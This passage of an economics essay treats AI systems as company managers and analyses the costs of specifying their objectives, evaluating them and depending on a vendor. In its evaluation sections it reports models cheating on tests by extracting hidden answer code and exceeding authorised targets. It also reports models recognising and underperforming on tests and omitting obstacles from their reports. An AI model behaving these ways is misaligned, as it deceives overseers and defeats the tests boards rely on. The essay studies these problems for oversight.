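| Warranty, indemnity or escrow from the vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Bonding |
| Account that the company funds for its AI manager | Nobody | Company | Neither, since the money remains the company's |
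| Insurance that the company buys for itself | Insurer | Company | Mostly residual loss, paid as a premium |

On this test, the constraints that Darapaneni and colleagues describe are bonding only if the vendor guarantees them. If the company configures them, they are monitoring, even though they operate inside the agent. If a vendor trains a model to refuse certain payments but doesn't guarantee that it always will, the refusal is a product feature that the company pays for in the price.

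Insurance that the company buys needs separate treatment because the insurer is neither the principal nor the agent. Most of the premium covers losses that the company would otherwise have borne, and the rest covers the insurer's expenses and profit. The company's total agency costs should therefore include the premium and only the losses that the insurer does not repay. The company should likewise count a vendor's warranty only once, either as the vendor's bonding expenditure or as the part of the price that pays for it.

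## The cost of specifying what the manager should do

Warranties and spending caps protect shareholders from some bad decisions, but someone still has to decide what the manager should achieve. Boards usually do this loosely for human executives. A chief executive's contract covers her pay, her notice period and a general duty to run the business, but not specific tasks such as keeping the factory roof in repair. An AI manager may need much fuller instructions. Specification cost is the cost of stating and correcting its objectives, limits and priorities. Most of this would count as monitoring under the 1976 definition, which includes operating rules, but human executives need so little specification that it rarely appears as a separate cost.

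### Why an executive's contract can stay vague

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side must do in every situation that might arise. Almost no real contract is complete, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons. People cannot foresee every situation, and writing terms for those they do foresee takes time and legal fees. A court may be unable to verify some things that matter, such as how hard a manager tried. The parties may also leave a question open on purpose, because they will know more later and can renegotiate then. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

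Such contracts work because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects to lose money, her job or her self-respect if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. A rule against disturbing anything would not solve the problem, since the boxes might hold equipment for trauma patients, and delivering them would then matter more than the vase. An experienced chief executive fills the gaps in her contract as the worker does, and she can ask the board when she is unsure.

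Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that developers who write an AI system's objective face much the same obstacles as people who write contracts, and that errors in the objective are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". But a human manager already has her own interests before she signs a contract. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a textbook result that a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that fully controlled even an agent with opposing goals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that with an AI agent, an incomplete specification can itself create the difference in goals.

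Renegotiation should be cheaper with an AI manager. An executive whose contract promises a bonus for growth may demand compensation before accepting a different target, but a board can change an AI manager's instructions by editing a document. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield caution that a more strategic system might withhold information to keep its original goal.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

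Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how much a principal can lose when an AI system's objective leaves something out. In their model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world, which for a company might include output, safety, the condition of the machines and the goodwill of customers. The principal's utility U rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The principal gives the system an objective that covers only J of the L attributes, and the system maximizes it.

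If the system settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Let C(s) ≤ 0 describe the states s that are possible with the available resources. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the set of states with

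C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then, however low a level of utility one picks, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push the principal down to it, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. As the system pours resources into the attributes in its objective, each addition is worth less to the principal, while the omitted attributes keep deteriorating.

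Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

The paper also examines two remedies. The first is for the system to keep every attribute omitted from its objective at its present level. Each gain on the objective would then be a real gain, but the system would have to protect many things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always covers what matters most at the time. This works in the model if the system wastes no resources, does not interfere with the revisions, and changes the world slowly enough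 for people to react. If the system might waste resources, the only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

### An instruction about operating margin

A hypothetical company has annual revenue of $100 million and operating costs of $90 million, including $6 million for maintenance. Its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) is 10 percent. The board tells its AI manager to raise the margin but forgets to mention maintenance. The law requires $2 million of that maintenance for safety, so the manager can cut at most $4 million.

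Suppose that withholding m million dollars of maintenance in a year causes m²/2 million dollars of later repairs and lost output. The company's net gain is then

m − m²/2.

| Maintenance withheld ($ million) | Reported margin | Later damage ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 14% | 8.0 | −4.0 |

The company had been spending slightly too much on maintenance, so a small cut helps. A manager that follows the instruction literally keeps cutting until it reaches the legal minimum. The board sees a margin of 14 percent and is pleased until the machines start to fail. If the manager withheld the money evenly over the year, a board that intervened after three months would stop it at the best point, when it had withheld $1 million. After six months the whole gain would be gone. A manager that made all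 its cuts in the first week would leave the board no time to intervene, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need the system to be slow.

After the breakdowns, the board orders the manager to spend $6 million a year on maintenance. The order gives up the $0.5 million that a small cut would have gained and leaves the target unchanged. The manager then closes a product line that earns only $1.5 million on revenue of $30 million. The remaining business earns $8.5 million on revenue of $70 million, so the margin rises to about 12.1 percent while profit falls by $1.5 million a year.

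The board's second correction replaces the margin with total operating profit over five years, including expected repairs, and requires approval before the manager closes a product line. If reopening the line takes a year, the two mistakes have cost $5.5 million, not counting the cost of reopening. If each correction took $0.2 million of directors', engineers' and accountants' time, the corrections cost $0.4 million. The $0.4 million is specification cost, and the $5.5 million is residual loss. The board could have justified spending another $0.5 million on the original instruction if this had at least a one in ten chance of preventing both mistakes. The new instruction still omits customer service, so the board may have to correct it again unless testing exposes the gap first.

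A vaguer instruction might have done less damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A strong reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than rewarding them for test scores. Similarly, a board that cannot measure the condition of its machines may do better without a numerical target for the margin.

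### Whether language models fill the gaps

A human executive would know that machines need maintenance, although one with a bonus tied to the margin and plans to retire soon might cut it anyway. An AI manager built on a language model would probably know it too. The system in the theorem has no information about what the principal wants beyond its objective, but a language model has learned from a large amount of text, including accounts of companies that neglected their equipment, so it can use an instruction as evidence of a wider purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called for something like this in 2018, arguing that AI systems must learn to predict what a community would condemn. If a model infers everything important that the objective omits and acts on it, the theorem no longer applies.

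An AI manager may not always fill gaps in its instructions as the principal would want. The agents in the July break-in knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so understanding what the principal wants is not enough if training has taught the system to pursue a measurable score. A model may also fill a gap with the wrong norm. The models in Anthropic's shop apparently treated customers as friends, applying a norm that works well outside a shop.

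General knowledge also leaves out details specific to the company. A model can learn from books that machines need maintenance, but not that this company can safely withhold $1 million but not $2 million. The safe amount depends on the company's machines and on how much risk its shareholders will accept.

The theorem describes the eventual result when a system optimises a fixed objective indefinitely. A manager that made modest changes and asked about large ones might never leave the range in which the company gains. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to combine a narrow target with strong pressure to meet it, but it does not predict how much a real company would lose. Very few language models have held executive authority, so it is not yet known how well they infer a board's unstated wishes in that role.

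### What the work consists of

A board that specifies an AI manager's job has to find out what the shareholders want, write objectives and limits, decide which take priority when they conflict, and revise them when circumstances change. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) models a small-scale version of this work, in which a client instructs a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI system. A board similarly stands between the shareholders and an AI manager. Kurz and colleagues focus on how the principals' knowledge reaches the agent, rather than on the traditional problem of how the principal can learn what the agent knows.

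Eliciting what the principals want is difficult because the system can only act on information it receives. In one example, an entrepreneur wants to invest €4 million and may have to pay a bill within the year. A balanced portfolio is best if the bill is €0.2 million, but only the most liquid of the three available portfolios will cover a bill of €1.8 million. A system that does not know the amount cannot choose the best portfolio in both cases, however capable it is, so it has to ask. Shareholders are harder to ask than a single client, because a pension fund may want steady dividends for thirty years while a hedge fund wants the company sold this year, and the shareholders of a listed company change every day.

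Asking people questions costs much more than running the model. Kurz and colleagues tested three ways of writing the instructions on 32 cases each, with simulated clients and managers. The system reached the prescribed decision in every case, whether the instructions were ordinary professional prose or a formal statement of the objective. With ordinary prose, it asked 20 questions. At an assumed price of €75 to the client and half an hour of the manager's time per question, the questions cost €3,852, while the model cost about $6. One of the more formal versions led to six extra questions, which added €1,122 and improved no decisions. This suggests that a board could write its instructions in plain business language. However, the system also had calculators and strict approval checks, and Kurz and colleagues ran each case only once.

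The principal has to leave the agent some freedom when she writes its objectives and limits. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) treats conveying goals to the agent as a separate step in delegation, and argues that the agent also needs enough discretion to be useful. Kurz and colleagues apply legal duties and the terms of the client's mandate before comparing any options, so an illegal option cannot be chosen for its high return. The system can choose any option that passes. A company could likewise apply a short list of firm prohibitions first, then give the system a broad objective for everything else.

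When objectives conflict, the system needs a rule for trading them off, and small details of the rule can change the decision. Suppose three portfolios score 9, 6 and 3 for return and 2, 6 and 9 for liquidity. If the system multiplies the two scores, it gets 18, 36 and 27 and chooses the balanced portfolio. If someone accidentally lists liquidity twice, it gets 36, 216 and 243 and chooses the most liquid one. A board could make the same mistake without noticing by listing "financial resilience" and "adequate cash reserves" as separate objectives.

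Finally, a good specification can go out of date. Kurz and colleagues had the system choose services using market data from December 2021, with an adverse scenario in which interest rates rose by 1.5 percentage points. The five-year government yield rose by almost 3 points by the end of 2022. Clients ended up about €78,000 worse off on average than under a reference service that held cash. The calculation combines real interest and exchange rates with invented growth figures, so it does not measure what real clients lost. The AI system had followed its instructions correctly, and only revising the scenarios could have helped.

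### Whether a bad instruction is an agency cost

The AI manager followed the board's instructions when it cut maintenance. The resulting $4 million loss is still residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, regardless of who was at fault.

Principal-cost theory, a more recent account of corporate governance, divides the costs of running a company into principal costs, which arise when investors exercise control, and agent costs, which arise when managers do. Both include honest mistakes as well as self-serving decisions. If a manager exactly carries out a faulty instruction from the owners' side, the resulting loss is therefore a principal cost. Moving control from one side to the other lowers one kind of cost and raises the other, so the best division depends on the company. Investors hire managers because they expect that they would make worse mistakes themselves.

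The label affects which remedy looks sensible. If the board blames the agent, it may buy more monitoring or replace the model, but an equally obedient replacement would make the same cut. Once the board recognises its own mistake, it may instead pay for better drafting, or write fewer rules and let the manager use its judgement. A detailed specification gives control back to the principals and brings back the mistakes that delegation was supposed to avoid.

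The label can also distort a comparison between managers. Suppose a human executive causes agent costs of 5 but quietly ignores the board's worst instructions. An AI manager causes agent costs of only 2, but it follows a bad instruction that costs the company another 4. The AI manager appears to save the shareholders 3 if we count only agent costs, but it costs them 1 more in total. Residual loss in the 1976 sense includes the extra 4, so it gives the right comparison.

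Kurz and colleagues offer a way to divide such a loss between the parties. Let F measure how good a decision is under the client's true mandate. Let a⁰ be the best decision with full information, aᴰ the best decision given what the client disclosed, aᵀ the best decision under the instructions the manager passed on, and aˣ the decision the system actually made. Then

F(a⁰) − F(aˣ) = [F(a⁰) − F(aᴰ)] + [F(aᴰ) − F(aᵀ)] + [F(aᵀ) − F(aˣ)].

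The brackets measure the loss from poor disclosure, poor translation and poor execution. Kurz and colleagues applied this to eight situations, using a program that followed its instructions perfectly, so execution caused no loss. When they left out the client's debts, two of the eight decisions broke the client's liquidity requirement. When they left out the manager's costs and working hours, two decisions required more supervision than the manager could supply. Changing the weight on the client's interests changed four decisions, but all four still satisfied every formal limit, so a check for rule violations would not have detected the changes.

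The division is less clear when the agent should have noticed the problem. Most boards would blame a human executive who let the machines decay, even if nobody had told her to maintain them. If boards come to expect the same common sense from AI managers, failing to question the instruction will also count as the agent's mistake. A vendor defending against a warranty claim would presumably argue for a lower standard.

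### Who writes the specification

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that automation can make managerial discretion less important. Owners delegate because managers can respond to events that nobody foresaw. If a decision is computable, owners can instead have a machine apply a rule continuously. Fagan's example is a newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers and collects payments without human help. In such a business, the duties of loyalty and care that govern managers' discretion would matter less, and a manager would resemble a trustee who looks after property. Fagan acknowledges that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion, because some changes are impossible to foresee.

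However, somebody has to choose the rules, and that person has discretion too. Suppose the finance director drafted the instruction to raise the operating margin, and her bonus depends on this year's margin. The AI manager doesn't benefit from the bonus, but by following the instruction it earns her one and loses the shareholders $4 million. The conflict of interest has moved from the person who runs the company to the person who configures the system, and Jensen and Meckling's analysis applies to her unchanged.

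A conflict of this kind may be easier to detect than an executive's. An executive can favour herself in a thousand small decisions that leave little trace, whereas an instruction is a document that directors can read. But a single biased instruction also affects every decision the system makes, and the bias may be hard to see. Kurz and colleagues propose stating the wealth manager's own interests openly and having the system maximise

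λV_C + (1 − λ)V_W,

where V_C is the value to the client, V_W the value to the wealth manager, and λ the weight on the client. In one of their cases λ is 0.85, which seems to put the client well ahead. But they measure the client's value in units of 10 percent of the client's initial wealth and the manager's in units of 1 percent. One euro for the manager therefore counts as much as

10 × (1 − 0.85)/0.85 ≈ 1.76

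euros for the client. In six of the eight situations, the system chose a higher tier of service than the one that was best for the client. The clients gave up between €1,178 and €2,264 of value, and the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381. These are invented cases, but a director who checked only the weight would have missed the problem in a real one.

In most companies the board has the authority to write the specification, but it meets only a few times a year and may lack the technical skill. The remaining human executives, the technical staff and outside consultants have more time or skill, but each may gain from particular targets. The vendor also shapes how the model interprets the specification. Kurz and colleagues recommend that a reviewer with no part in the commercial choices examine the objectives, scales and weights before the system uses them. For a company, this review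 would add a monitoring expense, but it should cost less than reviewing every decision that follows.

Fagan's argument is strongest for businesses like the newsletter, where a few rules cover almost everything and any bias in them would be easy to find. For an AI chief executive, the duty of loyalty would still matter, but courts would have to apply it to whoever chose the targets and weights.

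## The cost of evaluating an AI manager

After writing its instructions, a board still has to find out how a particular system will act on them. It can test the system before giving it any authority, and it has to test again whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change. Evaluation cost is what the company spends on this testing. It is separate from the cost of supervising a manager in office, because nobody carries out the decisions made in a test, and even a disastrous one costs the company only the price of the test. Boards also spend money on assessing human candidates, but they get a different kind of evidence.

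### Hiring a person and testing a system

A board choosing a human chief executive looks mainly at her past. Directors study the results of the companies she ran, call people who worked with her, and may limit her authority for the first six months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because she may have made only four or five very large decisions in her career, luck affected how they turned out, and she probably chose her own referees. But she made those decisions with real money and lived with the results for years, and she will be much the same person in the new job.

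An AI candidate has no such career, but a board can give it the same problem a hundred times, which helps distinguish an unreliable system from one that lacks an ability. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A system with a 91 percent chance of answering any question correctly would produce this result, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. So would a system that always answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly and always failed the rest. A company could keep the second system away from work it cannot do, but would have to check everything the first one did. Real systems fall somewhere between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*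 reports that on tasks taking an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The board can also give two candidates the same simulated crisis, such as a bank withdrawing its credit or a fire at the main factory. Such comparisons are harder to make fair than they seem. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. But Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model. If Fable had averaged 50 on its 113 tasks, its average on all 122 could have been from 46.3 to 53.7.

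A model's results also depend on its harness, the software that connects it to its tools and manages its memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on a set of unfamiliar puzzles with one harness and 62.7 percent with another. A board therefore has to test the whole system it plans to use, because it may learn little from a good score the same model earned with a different harness.

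An update can also make a candidate's record immediately out of date. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A board that relied on tests of the older model would have missed this change, even though it needs honest reports from its manager.

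Some evidence can remain valid after a small update. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, METR relied partly on its earlier assessment of GPT-5 because it saw no changes relevant to the dangers it was studying in the model's design, training incentives or permitted actions. A board could use the same test to decide whether an update is material, but the vendor would have to tell it what had changed.

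### Jobs longer than any test

An executive may need eighteen months to turn round a failing division, but very few tests last longer than a day or two. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the system's successes and failures. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

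A long job does not always need a long test. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row is still a one-hour task done a thousand times. A board can therefore use short trials to test how an AI manager handles refunds, even if it will handle them for years. The board would learn much less from short trials about how the manager would handle a turnaround, where a bad decision in March limits the choices left in September.

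Executive work is also messier than most tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. An executive negotiates with rivals and suppliers, works within a budget, and may not recover from one bad acquisition. Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

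Newer tests are closer to real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a new round of METR's measurements. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly where a computer could check the answer but were weaker where success required judgment. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, although METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

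Companies have also begun to test AI systems on tasks from their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two lead its index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Within that average, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing one type of code.

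Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models reach 80 percent reliability on real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These are Naam's own calculations, and part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task and therefore slower than employees who know the work. A board should still expect a candidate to do worse in its company than on a standard test, and it can measure the difference only by testing the candidate on the company's own tasks.

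A simulation could run through eighteen months of business in a day, but someone would have to invent the customers and competitors. If the simulated competitors never respond to a price cut, the test will favour a manager that cuts prices. Hadfield and Koh warn that even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow when many agents react to each other. They found few tests of AI agents in such settings in 2025.

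### Cheating on the test

A candidate can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats cheating attempts.

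| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A board would face the same problem with simpler scores. Suppose a candidate solves 50 of 100 problems honestly, cheats on 30 and fails at 20. Its score is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure and 80 percent if it counts as success. Discarding the 30 problems it cheated on gives 71 percent, but removes the problems on which the candidate was most likely to cheat. For a job with access to the company's accounts, the 30 cases of cheating probably matter more than any of the three scores.

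Developers can respond to this kind of evidence. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the test, but the company selling the model reported it, and a developer that knows which behaviour a test measures may remove that behaviour without removing similar ones.

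Developers can also tune a model to a well-known test, sometimes without meaning to. *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most for models in 2025, and that their topics were public. A board would therefore want some problems that no vendor has seen.

### Recognising the test

Some systems recognise when they are being tested, and more tests would not expose a system that behaves well only during them. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that signs of such awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. Among more recent models, METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

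Awareness of being tested distorts the results only if it changes how the system behaves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which models deliberately did worse on a test or otherwise adapted their behaviour to it. Suppose a system approves improper payments 5 percent of the time when it believes it is in office, and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the board will measure a failure rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the true rate.

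A clean result can therefore be hard to interpret. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a candidate is hiding its faults. If a system that hides its faults always passes a test and an honest one passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the board's estimate of that chance only to 11 percent. The board learns almost nothing about the candidate's honesty from the pass, though it does learn something about its ability.

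Human candidates also behave better in interviews, and new chief executives know when they are on probation. Boards partly compensate by asking people who saw the candidate at work when she was not trying to impress a future employer. The nearest equivalent for an AI candidate is a trial with the company's real documents, in which the system proposes decisions and a human executive makes them. Such a trial would be harder for the system to distinguish from the job, but the board would see only the results of the human's decisions. If the executive rejected an acquisition the system had proposed, the board would not find out what it would have earned. The system might also still behave differently once its proposals took effect.

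### What evaluation costs

A time-horizon evaluation at METR involves about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review the runs that look like cheating. In a closer investigation, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). At an assumed $5,000 a week per researcher, that work would cost $220,000, excluding computing.

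METR's budget is a poor guide to the market price of an evaluation. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets its money mainly from philanthropies and receives free computing credits from AI companies in return for helping to test their models. A board that commissioned a similar investigation would have to pay for both the work and the computing.

Computing costs are high when a test simulates a long job. The median OpenAI researcher's coding agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If an AI manager used the same amount, simulating one quarter (65 working days) would cost $156,000, and ten repetitions would cost $1.56 million. Running the simulation faster would save time but wouldn't lower the computing cost, because the system would still do the same work.

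The price of completing a given task is falling. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of what its predecessor cost. But evaluators need harder and longer tests as models improve, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) documents the rising cost of benchmark runs. A board's evaluation bill could therefore keep growing even as each unit of computing gets cheaper.

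Errors in the tests add costs. METR (2026) estimated in March that uncertainty about how long people need for its tasks might justify cutting its time-horizon estimates for leading models by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60 percent. It also corrected a statistical mistake in its published figures that month. An evaluator with such errors must either pay experts to check the tests or accept more uncertainty in the results. A company that hired an AI manager based on a faulty test would later bear the cost of the error as residual loss.

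### Ruling out rare failures

The failures that matter most to shareholders may be too rare to appear in a short test. Suppose that a system has a probability p of making a ruinous decision in a crisis, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A board can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p if a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

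n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, the board needs about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials with no further failures.

The table assumes that writing and checking a scenario costs $200 and that running and scoring it costs $20. Both figures are invented.

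| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost of first evaluation | Cost of each repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $66,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $660,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $6.6 million | $600,000 |

The board has to repeat the evaluation after each material update, because the 3,000 trials were run on the old system. Three updates in a year would add $180,000 to the middle row. The repetitions are cheap only if the scenarios remain secret. When METR tests openly available models on its private tasks, it uses only providers that keep none of the data, and a board would want the same promise from its vendor.

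The trials must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. On about two thirds of medium-length tasks, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, so running one crisis 3,000 times would mostly show how the system handles that crisis. The board needs something closer to 3,000 different crises. If a system never failed on a set as large as METR's 228 tasks, its failure rate could still be up to 1.3 percent. With only METR's 31 longest tasks, the limit would be about 9 percent. A reported failure rate of zero therefore means little without the number and variety of the trials.

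Faulty scenarios make the search even harder. If 1 percent of the 3,000 scenarios wrongly classify a sound decision as ruinous, the test will produce about 30 false alarms. Someone must investigate all of them, because a single real failure would end the clean record. Scenarios that never detect a ruinous decision are worse, because they add clean trials without adding evidence.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on the cost of a failure. If the manager faces 20 such decisions a year and each failure costs $10 million, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 costs an average of $200,000 a year, and a rate of 1 in 100 costs $2 million. The tests in the middle row of the table could then pay for themselves within a year if they kept the board from appointing the worse system. If a failure costs only $10,000, the better system saves just $1,800 a year, and the company should skip the tests and correct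 mistakes as they happen. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that for some tasks with serious consequences, the cost of monitoring and assurance could make a human the cheaper choice.

No board has evidence that its human chief executive fails less than once in 1,000 crises. Demanding such evidence only of an AI manager would repeat the mistake of comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one. A board still has reason to ask for more evidence from the AI than from a human executive, because the AI has no career to lose and could make the same mistake at many companies at once.

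### Sharing the work

Companies that use the same model would learn much of the same information from testing it, so they could save money by testing it together. If 100 companies shared the 3,000 trials in the example, each would pay $6,600 for the first evaluation instead of $660,000. But if the results were public, a company could wait for the others to pay. METR avoids this problem because it is funded by philanthropy, but it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. Its list of recent models without a time horizon includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Vendors could pay instead and recover the cost from their customers, but they would be paying for judgments of their own products. Insurers might have a better reason to contribute, since they need failure rates to set premiums.

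Shared evaluators also depend on vendors for access. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR changed none of its conclusions because of that review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. A board reading such a report gets the expert's opinion without most of the reasons for it. Boards that paid for a joint evaluation could insist on seeing more, at least under a promise of confidentiality.

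Shared trials can reveal how often a model invents figures, gives in to flattery or cheats on impossible tasks under standard conditions, but they cannot cover a particular company's instructions, tools, spending limits and staff. METR believes the wording of a task and the prompts in the harness affect how often a model cheats, so even a trait that seems inherent to the model may change with the company's instructions. The company in the earlier example, which told its AI manager to raise the operating margin, would have had to test that instruction with its own accounts to discover the cuts to maintenance.

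Each company would therefore add its own trials. At the same invented prices, 300 private scenarios would cost $66,000, ten times the company's share of the joint evaluation, and would rule out only failure rates above 1 percent. The company would have to rerun them after rewriting its instructions or adding a tool, even if the model stayed the same. After a material update to the model, it would have to repeat both the private and the shared trials, and the vendor may decide when to make such an update.

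## Dependence on the model vendor

Jensen and Meckling argued that a manager has more room to depart from the owners' interests when she is expensive to replace. A board can stop an AI manager in a minute, but preparing another company's model to replace it may take months. Until then, the board may have to put up with poor decisions from the system and poor terms from the vendor.

If replacing the manager would cost $3 million and the company expects to use the replacement for five years, switching saves money only if the current manager costs the company over $600,000 a year more than the replacement would. Human chief executives may be able to cost a company much more than this before the board replaces them, since Taylor estimated that the average board acts as if replacing one costs shareholders at least $200 million. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI managers.

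### Hold-up

In economics, a relationship-specific investment is one that is worth much more within one business relationship than outside it. Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year for a model and spends $2 million adapting its procedures to that model. Before spending the $2 million, the company could have chosen any of several equally good vendors. Afterwards, switching would mean spending another $2 million. If the company needs a model for four more years, the vendor can nearly double the price before switching becomes cheaper than staying.

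In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed this danger, which economists call hold-up. The amount at risk, here $2 million, is the part of an investment's value that the company would lose by moving to its next-best partner. Oliver Williamson, another economist, stressed that a buyer who had many possible suppliers before signing a contract may have only one afterwards. A company that foresees this can ask for a long contract, buy the supplier, or invest less in the relationship. But a long contract would have gaps, because nobody can list every change a vendor might make to a model.

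Vendors also have reasons to restrain themselves. A vendor that publishes one price for everyone cannot easily charge a dependent customer more, and a general increase would put off new customers. Large customers may be less protected. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company typically uses custom contracts with large partners, which leave more room for individual terms in either side's favour.

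### What ties a company to a model

A company's instructions may depend on how one model interprets them. Its engineers have connected that model to the accounts, the bank and the suppliers' ordering systems. The manager may also have stored its memory of past decisions in a form that another system cannot use, and the board can learn little about a different model from its existing test results.

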